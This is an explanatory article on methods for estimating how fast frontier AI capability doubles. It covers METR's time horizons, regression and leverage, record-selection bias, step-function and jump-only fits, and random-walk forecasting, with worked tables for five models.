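# Estimating how fast frontier AI capability doubles from few data points

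## What a doubling time is and what data it rests on

The doubling time of frontier AI capability is the time the best available AI takes to double its result on some measure. The usual measure is the length of task an AI model can complete, defined as the working time a skilled person would need for the same task. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, introduced this measure in March 2025, and most published doubling times rest on its data. Forecasters care about the doubling time because small changes in it greatly shift the dates they predict. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by METR's Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), extended its trend line to month-long software tasks. The line reached them around mid-2029 at the average pace of 2019–2025, and as early as 2027 at the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025.

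The capability frontier at a given date is the highest measured score of any AI model released by then. A record-setting model is one that outscores every earlier model when it is released. Other releases don't change the frontier.

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Task lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes at equal intervals make an ever steeper curve on an ordinary chart. On a log scale, where each step up stands for one doubling, the same four points lie on a straight line. With y for the frontier and t for time, the line is

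log₂(y) = a + bt

Here a is the height of the line at the starting date and b is its slope, the number of doublings per unit of time. The doubling time is 1/b, so a slope of two doublings a year means a doubling time of half a year.

A doubling time of T days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/T) per year. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019–2025, or about 3.4x a year. In January 2026, METR published estimates of 131 days (about 7x a year) for AI models since 2023 and 89 days (about 17x a year) for AI models since 2024. Over two years, a doubling time of 207 days gives growth of about 12x, while 89 days gives nearly 300x.

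### From task results to a time horizon

A percentage score is a poor basis for a doubling time, since an AI model that already solves 60% of a benchmark cannot double its score. METR therefore converts success rates into human working time. Its estimates rest on a task suite, a fixed set of tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores every attempt. In one of the easiest tasks, which takes a person about three seconds, the AI model must pick out the shell script from four file names. In a nine-minute task, it must find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In an eight-hour task, it must write custom graphics-chip code to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

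METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the same tasks and timed them. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts only, so successes after one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours (an ordinary average would give two and a half). For tasks with too few valid human attempts, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29% of METR's current suite.

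Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as human time grows. METR summarises that decline by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to each AI model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

In this formula, p is the probability that the AI model succeeds and t is the working time a skilled human needs for the task. The parameters h and β are fitted separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

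An imaginary AI model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 has a 50% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task. The formula gives it a 77% chance on a 15-minute task, which is two halvings shorter, and 23% on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 12 minutes. That fivefold drop from the 50% horizon is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

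Thomas Kwa of METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI model can replace with a 50% success rate. People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that the model can work by itself for two hours, but AI models usually finish a task much faster than a person would. The horizon is also not the longest task the model can complete. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the original paper and still succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours. One line in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* does describe the horizon as the longest task, before the text goes on to explain the logistic method correctly.

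The 50% is also an average over tasks, and success rates vary widely between them. On its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the older suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest.

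### From horizons to a trend line

In the second stage, METR plots the log of each horizon against the date the developer first announced the AI model, then fits a straight line by least squares, the standard method for drawing a line through scattered points. The slope of that line gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the first stage doesn't use release dates. METR's method of computing horizons doesn't force later AI models onto an exponential, so the straightness of the line is an empirical finding.

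Working in logs also keeps the slope from being affected by an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor. If every horizon is too long by a factor c, then log₂(cy) = log₂(c) + a + bt, so the line moves up but its slope doesn't change. This is why Kwa and colleagues could get almost the same doubling time from 80% horizons (204 days) as from the much longer 50% horizons (207 days). It also helps explain why individual horizons shifted a good deal but the doubling time changed by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. An error that grows with task length does change the slope, because later AI models get their horizons from longer tasks.

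### Why the Epoch Capabilities Index has no doubling time

Some measures of AI progress have a slope but no doubling time. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per AI model. Like METR, Epoch AI treats results as depending on an AI model's ability and a task's difficulty, but it doesn't tie that scale to human working time or anything else outside the benchmarks. This lets it pool very different tests, but it also makes the index's zero and unit arbitrary.

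The doubling time of such a score depends on where the scale's zero is set. If a hypothetical index rises from 140 to 150 in a year, it would take 14 years to double from 140 at that rate. Subtracting 100 from every score changes nothing about the AI models, but the index then rises from 40 to 50 and would take only four years to double from 40. Growth is ten points a year in both versions, which is why analysts report ECI growth in points a year.

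Two slopes on the same index can also be compared fairly, though their ratio doesn't give a doubling time. METR made such a comparison in a November 2026 study of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and has its own version of the ECI. As The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

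Getting a doubling time from the ECI requires converting its points into another measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* repeats a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. An ECI gain of 15 points a year would then correspond to three doublings, or one every four months. This conversion is only as accurate as the rule, which comes from AI models that METR has already measured.

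Minutes are a better unit than index points, since they have a true zero and twice as many minutes is twice as long, but they may not measure capability evenly. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal steps, as Celsius does for temperature. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis gives this some support. They estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time is still well defined as a fact about task length, but some doublings may represent more progress than others.

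### How few data points there are

Kwa and colleagues estimated their 2019–2025 trend from 12 frontier AI models. Only seven of these were from 2024 and 2025, so the team had low confidence in the separate, faster trend for those years.

In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 AI models it had measured before. Of those 14, 11 were record-setting models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed substantial changes to the software through which they use tools, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. For the years before 2023, METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its long-run trend line combines results from two suites.

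Measured human times are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest AI models. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old one, but only 5 of the 31 have measured human times, compared with 6 of the 14. METR relies on estimates for the other 26. Kwa, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham, warns that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

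Five of the AI models in METR's January post are enough to illustrate most doubling-time calculations. The horizons and intervals below are METR's, and the last two columns are calculated using arithmetic.

| AI model (developer) | Release date | 50% time horizon, minutes | METR's interval, minutes | Days since GPT-4 | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | 0 | 1.81 |
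| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 | 713 | 5.91 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 | 764 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 | 877 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 | 986 | 8.32 |

The horizon grew about 91-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. But the horizon of o3 is almost exactly twice that of its neighbour in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two came out only 51 days apart, so that pair alone would give a doubling time of 51 days. Two points are too few for a published estimate, but even with 11, a single point still affects the result considerably.

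The five rows are a subset for illustration, and they leave a gap of almost two years after GPT-4 that METR's full set partly fills. Estimates calculated from them do not replace METR's own fit. The horizons on METR's tracker no longer match the January table exactly, because on 3 March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

The series remains hard to extend, even with newer AI models. In early September 2026, the latest addition to METR's tracker was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from 8 May. It came with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The suite was reaching its ceiling, the point at which an AI model solves nearly all the tasks and its score becomes only a lower bound. METR also cautions against treating the tracker as a complete record of the most capable AI models.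 In early September, it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, among others.

METR has since moved to harder tasks. It published a new capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the updated plot includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks should let METR measure longer time horizons, but analysts cannot just add the new points to the old trend line. When METR last revised its suite, in January, its estimated doubling time for the years since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though both fits used largely the same AI models.

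## Fitting an exponential to record-setting models

An analyst has to decide which AI models to include before fitting a line, and METR leaves some of the models it measures out of its trend. Kwa and colleagues measured 16 models and excluded four as near-frontier, which left 12 for the trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies a stricter rule and keeps only record-setters. METR (2026) counted 17 record-setters among 33 models on the old task suite.

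Whether a model sets a record can depend on small differences in score or release date. On that suite, xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes, Claude Opus 4.1 had 114 and GPT-5 had 138. Opus 4.1 came out on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, and would not have set a record if it had come out after GPT-5. Its five-minute lead over Grok 4 was much smaller than the width of METR's intervals, which ran from about 50 minutes to more than 200 for both models.

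The estimated doubling time depends on which models are included in the fit. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) recalculated horizons for 18 AI models from March 2023 to December 2025 and fitted a trend to all of them, whether or not they set a record. The first doubling time below is his, and the others come from least-squares fits to subsets of his rounded horizons.

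| AI models in the fit | Number | Doubling time, days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 130 |
| Record-setters only | 12 | 142 |
| OpenAI only | 10 | 134 |
| Anthropic only | 7 | 103 |

Here the record rule gives slower growth because it excludes Claude 3 Opus and a November 2023 version of GPT-4, which came out 12 and 8 months after the original GPT-4 but scored below it. Without those low early points, the fitted line starts higher and rises more slowly. Anthropic's doubling time is so short partly because its series begins in March 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, which has the lowest horizon of the 18 models. OpenAI's series includes the previous year, when horizons hardly grew. A one-company fit is the right way to estimate that company's pace, but it is weak evidence about the frontier.

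Another option is to use only whole-number releases, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. This rule doesn't use scores, although developers choose names knowing roughly how good a model is. However, it leaves little data. METR's January horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5 give a doubling time of 148 days, but a line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit gives no estimate of error.

### Why records tend to be lucky

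An AI model's measured horizon reflects both its ability and some luck, such as whether the suite contains tasks that suit the model. Lucky models are more likely to set records, so the measured horizons of record-setters are too long on average.

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates this with programs that guess coin flips. One such program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 flips right, but among 1,000 independent programs, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. If one does, a leaderboard would show at least 90% accuracy on a task where no program can really beat 50%, and the winner would most likely fall back towards 50% on new flips.

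Luck inflates the best score more as more models are tested. Suppose several equally capable AI models have scores with independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The best score then overshoots the true value by an average of 0.56σ with two models, 1.16σ with five and 1.54σ with ten. A constant overshoot raises the fitted line without changing its slope, so the doubling time is biased only if the overshoot grows.

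The number of contenders for each record may well be growing, since Gulyas's set has two AI models from 2023, seven from 2024 and nine from 2025. Suppose σ is 0.3 doublings and the number of equally capable contenders for each record rises from two to ten over two years. The overshoot then grows by about 0.3 doublings. With a true doubling time of 200 days, the frontier would rise by 3.65 doublings in that period, but the records would rise by about 3.95. The estimated doubling time would be about 185 days.

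The real bias is probably smaller, because newer AI models are usually better than older ones and don't need luck to beat them. Statisticians study such cases with the linear drift model, which adds a constant drift to independent noise (*Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, 2010). *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (2011) traces the model to work on athletic records in the 1980s. Without drift, the nth observation has a 1/n chance of being a record (*Records in stochastic processes*, 2012). Noise alone would produce about four records among 33 AI models, far fewer than the 17 that METR counted.

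METR's intervals also overstate how much luck affects which models set records. Kwa and colleagues found that errors are highly correlated between AI models, since an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon. The intervals include this shared error, even though it doesn't help one model beat another.

When METR changed its evaluation software, it ran five AI models again on the old tasks, which gives a rough test of the selection effect. If records are partly luck, record-setters should tend to do worse the second time. Three of the four did: GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, o3 from 94 to 78 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 56 to 59. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not set a record, rose from 122 to 164. These results fit the selection effect, but the sample is very small, and METR suspects that the old software got better performance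 out of GPT-4o and o3.

Despite this bias, there is a good case for fitting only the record-setting models. The doubling time is supposed to describe the best available AI, but a trend through every release also depends on which weaker models developers happen to release. A run of small, cheap models would pull the line down even though the best ones were still available. The selection effect looks modest by comparison, and fitting all the measured models as well is an easy check on it.

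### The least-squares slope

Let xᵢ be the release date of AI model i in days and yᵢ the log₂ of its horizon. Least squares chooses the line a + bx that minimises the sum of squared vertical misses:

S = Σ(yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)²

At the minimum, the derivatives of S with respect to a and b are both zero. The derivative for a gives a = ȳ − bx̄, where x̄ and ȳ are the averages, so the line always passes through the average point. Substituting this into the derivative for b gives the slope:

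b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The slope is therefore a weighted sum of the log horizons, where yᵢ has weight (xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx. An AI model's influence on the slope is proportional to the distance between its release date and the average date, so models released near the average date have almost no effect.

The standard error follows from these weights. If the errors are independent and all have standard deviation σ, the variance of b is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which simplifies to σ²/Sxx. The analyst doesn't know σ and estimates it from the residuals eᵢ, the misses that remain after the fit:

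s² = Σeᵢ² / (n − 2)

standard error of b = s / √Sxx

The divisor is n − 2 because fitting the line estimates two numbers, a and b, from the data. A longer window increases Sxx and makes the slope more precise, while an extra AI model near the average date barely improves the precision.

Leverage measures how strongly one point pulls the line towards itself:

Lᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Sxx

If yᵢ rises by one doubling, the fitted line at that date rises by Lᵢ doublings, where Lᵢ is the point's leverage. Leverage depends only on the dates. For a straight line, the leverages add up to 2 and none can exceed 1. If a point's leverage is 1, the line must pass exactly through it.

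All of this assumes that the true trend is one fixed straight line and that each model deviates from it by an independent error of the same typical size. METR's data don't fully meet these conditions. Errors shared by all the models don't change the slope, which is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. Other links between errors matter more. Because the record rule requires each point to be higher than the last, a lucky record affects which later models can enter the fit. Developers also often build on their previous model, which can carry a lead or a lag forward. If this makes neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign, the formula understates the slope's uncertainty.

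### The five-model example

For example, the five models tabulated earlier, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, have an average release date 668 days after GPT-4's and an average log₂ horizon of 6.14.

| AI model | Days from average date | log₂ of horizon | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −668 | 1.81 | 1.72 | +0.09 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +45 | 5.91 | 6.44 | −0.53 | 0.20 |
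| o3 | +96 | 6.92 | 6.77 | +0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | +209 | 7.74 | 7.52 | +0.22 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +318 | 8.32 | 8.24 | +0.08 | 0.37 |

The numerator of the slope formula is 3,987 and Sxx is 602,270, so b is 0.00662 doublings a day, or one doubling every 151 days. The squared residuals add up to 0.364, so s is √(0.364/3), or 0.35 doublings. Dividing s by √Sxx, which is 776, gives a standard error for b of 0.00045 doublings a day.

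With five points and two fitted numbers, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for large samples. This gives a slope between 0.0052 and 0.0080 doublings a day, or a doubling time between 124 and 193 days. The doubling-time interval is wider on the slow side because doubling time is the inverse of the slope.

GPT-4 has almost half of the total leverage. If METR had measured its horizon as twice as long, the fitted line at GPT-4's date would have risen by 0.94 doublings. The same change to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have raised the line at its date by only 0.20 doublings. In effect, the fit runs from GPT-4 to the middle of the other four points, and a line drawn between those two points gives a doubling time of 154 days. Without GPT-4, the doubling time falls to 120 days.

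GPT-4's residual is small because its leverage of 0.94 forces the line close to its point, whether or not the measured horizon is accurate. METR's interval for GPT-4 spans more than two doublings, so the fit depends heavily on a quite uncertain estimate. METR's own fits depend less on GPT-4 because they spread the leverage across more AI models, especially ones from 2024.

### What a high R-squared shows

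R-squared is the share of the variation in log horizons that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σeᵢ² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Kwa and colleagues report R-squared values of 0.96 or more, depending on the data and method, and cite the good fit as their reason for using an exponential. The five-model example has an R-squared of 0.986. But the denominator in R-squared grows with the total rise in the data, so any series that climbs steadily over several orders of magnitude will have a high value.

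A straight line can fit the log horizons closely even when the doubling time changes partway through. Suppose 12 AI models come out at equal intervals, and the horizon doubles once in each of the first five intervals and twice in each of the remaining six. The doubling time halves after the fifth interval, yet a straight line through the log horizons has an R-squared of 0.975.

METR's original time horizons ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, almost 12 doublings. For 12 points spread evenly over that range, an R-squared of 0.96 would mean a typical error of about 0.7 doublings, or a factor of 1.7. An error of that size matters a great deal in a fit covering only one or two years.

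Fitting only the record-setting models can also raise R-squared, because a series of records can only go up. In Gulyas's data, R-squared is 0.85 for all 18 AI models and 0.88 for the 12 record-setters.

Kwa and colleagues found that a straight line in minutes and a hyperbola both fitted the data poorly. This is good evidence against growth by a constant number of minutes each year, but it doesn't rule out a curve that bends gently on the log scale. They considered more flexible curves but decided that with only 12 frontier AI models, the extra parameters would probably fit noise.

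### Whether the logistic curve creates the trend

Some critics suspect that METR's method produces the exponential by itself. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from late 2025, argues that the trend follows "almost tautologically" from fitting a logistic curve to each AI model's results. The post recalculates the horizons using only each model's overall accuracy, not which tasks it solved, with the steepness β fixed at 0.7. The recalculated horizons fall on the same straight line on a log scale.

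This works because METR spaced the task lengths in its original suite roughly evenly on a log scale, from one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings. If an AI model solves almost every task shorter than its horizon and almost none longer, each doubling of the horizon adds about six percentage points to its accuracy. One commenter on the post gives accuracies of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Their horizons on that suite were 94, 138 and 289 minutes, so from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 accuracy rose nine points while the horizon tripled.

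Refits described in the replies are strong evidence that the logistic curve is not responsible for the exponential trend. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replaced the curve with a straight-line decline in success against log task length and still got an exponential trend. Another commenter estimated the success rate at each length using only tasks of similar length. This gave a similar trend but wider intervals, because a logistic fit also uses results from much shorter and longer tasks. After seeing these refits, the post's author was moving towards the view that the logistic fit doesn't matter.

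Later work is consistent with this. Gulyas used isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. It gave a doubling time of 130 days, compared with 121 for the logistic method on the same 18 AI models, and its squared error on results left out of the fit was 8% lower. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logistic method's straight-line dependence on log task length with a flexible curve shared by all AI models. They do not dispute the exponential growth either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used a different curve, in which success rates decay exponentially with human time, on a separate set of mathematical programming problems. The rankings closely matched those from METR's method, and the horizons were of the same order of magnitude.

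The METR employee's explanation is that AI models' scores on these log-spaced tasks have improved at a roughly linear rate. The method doesn't guarantee this; if accuracy had stalled for a year, the horizons would have stalled too. The even spacing explains why accuracy alone is enough to recover the trend, but it doesn't create the trend. If the curve fits well, adding more short tasks would raise accuracy without changing the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues reweighted their suite to other distributions of task length, one of several checks that left their results largely unchanged.

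The choice of scale affects how large the progress looks. On an accuracy scale, the gain from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 is nine points in seven months, which sounds much less dramatic than a tripling, though both figures are correct.

The post is more convincing when it points out how few tasks recent horizons are based on. Frontier models had horizons between one and four hours in 2025, and the original suite has only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of those lasting two to four. The logistic curve could not fit both results closely, and it put the model's horizon at 59 minutes. The choice of curve can therefore matter a good deal for a single AI model, even if the long-run trend holds regardless.

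That sensitivity is growing as AI models approach the suite's ceiling. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had shortened the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Such an uneven correction changes the slope of the fitted line, which an error shared by all the models would not do.

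## Treating the frontier as steps and jumps

The capability frontier moves only when a new AI model beats the old record, whereas a fitted line rises a little every day. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, GPT-4 held the record for 352 days before Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points.

Other technologies advance in steps too. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) followed 29 specifications of electronic components through the catalogues of two distributors. Each year's benchmark was the level that only the best 1% of products reached, and the frontier was the best benchmark so far. They counted a rise of more than about 26% as an advance. Unbroken runs of advance years lasted a single year in 78% of cases. In three-year windows that opened with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the gain on average, compared with a third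 under steady growth. Some of that concentration arises because each window opens with a year picked for its large gain, so the next two years tend to look slow beside it. But M'Hamdi and Jeong also cite a 2005 study by Sood and Tellis, who found step-like paths in 14 technologies from four markets.

An analyst can account for the standstills by either filling in the days between records or ignoring those days and counting only the jumps.

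### Filling in the days between records

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses both common ways to turn a list of record-setting models into one value per day. The first, "daily max", carries the best score forward until a new record replaces it, which makes a staircase on a chart. A straight line fitted to this staircase is called a step-function fit. The second, "daily interpolated", draws a straight line on the log scale from each record to the next and takes a value from it for every day.

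The step function shows the best AI that people could use on a given day. It jumps at each record-setting release because nobody outside the developer could use Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the day before it came out. Interpolation treats releases as occasional samples of steadily improving capability, which may be closer to what happens inside a company that trains and tests a model for months before releasing it. But an interpolated line needs a record at both ends, so the series stops at the latest record, while the step function can extend to today.

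The five-model table shows how much the staircase and interpolation can differ. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes 713 days later. Interpolating between them puts the frontier at 19 minutes on 13 May 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o that day, and METR measured its horizon at about 5 minutes on the new task suite. The staircase's value of 3.5 minutes was much closer. Interpolation gave too high a value because it spread the growth evenly over the period, when most of it came late.

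Epoch AI includes the interpolated form because more frequent releases can make progress look faster on a staircase. Suppose the underlying technology improves by two doublings a year. With one release a year, the staircase falls steadily further behind until the next release, and is one doubling behind on average. With a release every three months, it is a quarter of a doubling behind on average. If developers move from yearly to quarterly releases during the window, the staircase rises by an extra 0.75 doublings, even though the technology improved at the same rate throughout.

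### The jump-only growth rate

The jump-only model doesn't fill in the days at all. Let y₀, y₁, …, yₘ be the log₂ horizons of successive record-setting models, released on days t₀, t₁, …, tₘ. Each record is a jump of

Jᵢ = yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁

and the growth rate g is the total size of the jumps divided by the time they took:

g = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₘ) / (tₘ − t₀)

Written out, the sum of the jumps is (y₁ − y₀) + (y₂ − y₁) + … + (yₘ − yₘ₋₁). Every horizon except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

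g = (yₘ − y₀) / (tₘ − t₀)

The doubling time is 1/g, and it depends only on the two end points.

In the five-model table, the jumps are 4.10, 1.01, 0.82 and 0.58 doublings. They add up to the 6.5 doublings in 986 days calculated earlier, or one every 151 days. An average jump of 1.63 doublings every 246.5 days gives the same answer, because the number of jumps also cancels. If METR had measured o3's horizon at 150 minutes instead of 121, the jump to o3 would have been 0.31 doublings larger and the jump to GPT-5 0.31 smaller, so the doubling time would still have been 151 days.

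Errors in the middle of the window don't affect the estimate, but what happens at its edges does. For example, the doubling time is 166 days if the window closes the day before Claude Opus 4.5's release, and 151 days if it closes one day later.

The jump from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is by far the largest of the four, but it may have been a smaller advance than it looks. About 3.1 of its 4.1 doublings lie below 30 minutes, mostly in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises.

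### Shocks that persist

If progress follows a random walk with drift, the right way to estimate growth is to use only the first and last data points, even when there are few to begin with. In this process, each period's value is the previous value plus a fixed average change and a random shock.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set this model against the usual one. They studied costs, such as the price of solar panels, and worked with yearly data. With yₜ for the log of the cost in year t, the usual regression is

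yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

where μ is the trend and eₜ is that year's random error. The random walk with drift is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is now the drift and nₜ is that year's shock. Applying the second equation repeatedly gives

yₜ = y₀ + μt + (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ)

The two forms differ only in the last term. Under the fixed trend, an unusually good year doesn't affect the next year's value, which varies around the same line as before. In the random walk, every shock stays in the total permanently.

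Suppose a new AI model's horizon is one doubling longer than the trend predicted. A forecaster who assumes a fixed trend treats the extra doubling as temporary and expects slow growth until the trend line catches up. A forecaster who assumes a random walk adds the doubling to every later forecast.

How useful the middle points are also depends on this difference. In a random walk, the last value already contains every shock so far, so once the first and last values are known, the ones in between add nothing to the estimate of the drift. Farmer and Lafond note that their average of yearly changes needs only two points. The middle values still help estimate the size of the shocks. Under the fixed trend, each point has a separate error, so averaging over more points helps and least squares is the better method.

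To see how well the random walk forecasts, Farmer and Lafond went back to earlier dates in the histories of 53 improving technologies. At each date they estimated the drift from the last five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. If the shocks are independent, the theory says that the mean squared error, measured in units of the estimated shock variance, should be

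(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

for a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes. The τ inside the bracket comes from new shocks piling up, and τ²/m comes from having estimated the drift imperfectly. The factor in front allows for the shock variance being an estimate too.

The real errors grew with τ about as the formula predicts, but were roughly twice as large. Assuming that good years tend to follow good years, and bad years bad ones, closed the gap. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average than the fixed trend, especially over short periods. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later tested a model that ties costs to cumulative production instead of time. That model did only slightly better, and its forecasts mostly missed in the same direction.

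This is decent evidence that shocks to technologies persist, but it doesn't apply directly to AI. Most of the series were too short to test formally whether they follow a random walk. They also track costs, which can rise again, whereas a series of record highs never falls. Whether a shock to AI horizons persists depends on its cause. A real advance persists because a released model usually stays available and its developer can build on it, but a lucky measurement doesn't, because the luck doesn't carry over to the next model.

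The data contain both, and the five models show at least one apparent return to the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about half a doubling below the fitted line, and 51 days later o3 was back above it. With so few points, the return could easily be chance.

Applying the random walk to AI models requires one change, because releases don't come at yearly intervals. Longer waits leave more time for shocks, so the natural assumption is that the variance of a jump grows in proportion to the wait before it. With dᵢ for the wait in days and K² for the shock variance per day:

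K² = (1/(m − 1)) Σ(Jᵢ − g·dᵢ)² / dᵢ

standard error of g = K / √(tₘ − t₀)

Each term compares a jump with the growth expected in the time since the previous jump, so a doubling after 50 days is a much bigger surprise than one after 150 days.

### The methods side by side

The table compares four methods, first on all five models and then without GPT-4. The standard errors are percentages of the slope. For the two daily methods, they are the values that ordinary regression software would print.

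| Method | Doubling time from GPT-4, days | Standard error | Doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, days | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the AI models | 151 | 7% | 120 | 19% |
| Jump-only | 151 | 27% | 113 | 43% |
| Step function, daily | 152 | 2.5% | 129 | 2.7% |
| Interpolated, daily | 149 | 0.4% | 129 | 1.4% |

From GPT-4 onwards, the doubling times are almost identical, but from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards they range from 113 to 129 days. The jump-only, least-squares and interpolated slopes differ over this shorter window because they average the same growth rates between successive records using different weights.

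| Stretch | Doubling time within it, days | Weight in jump-only | Weight in least squares | Weight in interpolated fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 50 | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 137 | 41% | 49% | 56% |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 40% | 37% | 35% |

Jump-only growth weights each stretch by its length. The interpolated fit, a regression on daily values, puts more weight on the middle of the window and less on its edges. Growth was fastest at the very start, which the interpolated fit gives half the weight that jump-only does, so the interpolated doubling time is longer. Least squares on the four models gives a doubling time between the two.

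The step-function fit also gives 129 days, but for a different reason. A jump on day t of a window of T days has

6t(T − t)/T²

times the influence that it has in the jump-only calculation. This factor is 1.5 for a jump in the middle of the window and zero for a jump at either end. The jump to o3 gets a factor of 0.91, and the jump to GPT-5 gets 1.44. Claude Opus 4.5 set its record on the final day, so its 0.58 doublings count for practically nothing. The fit sees about 2.1 doublings in 273 days instead of 2.4. More generally, a step-function fit responds late to a new record, which gains influence only as it stays at the frontier.

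The agreement from GPT-4 onwards is weaker evidence than it seems. All the methods use the same measurements, and the stretch from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets between 72% and 81% of the weight in the three weighted averages. The step-function fit matches them partly by luck, because overweighting the jump to Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost exactly offsets ignoring the jump to Claude Opus 4.5.

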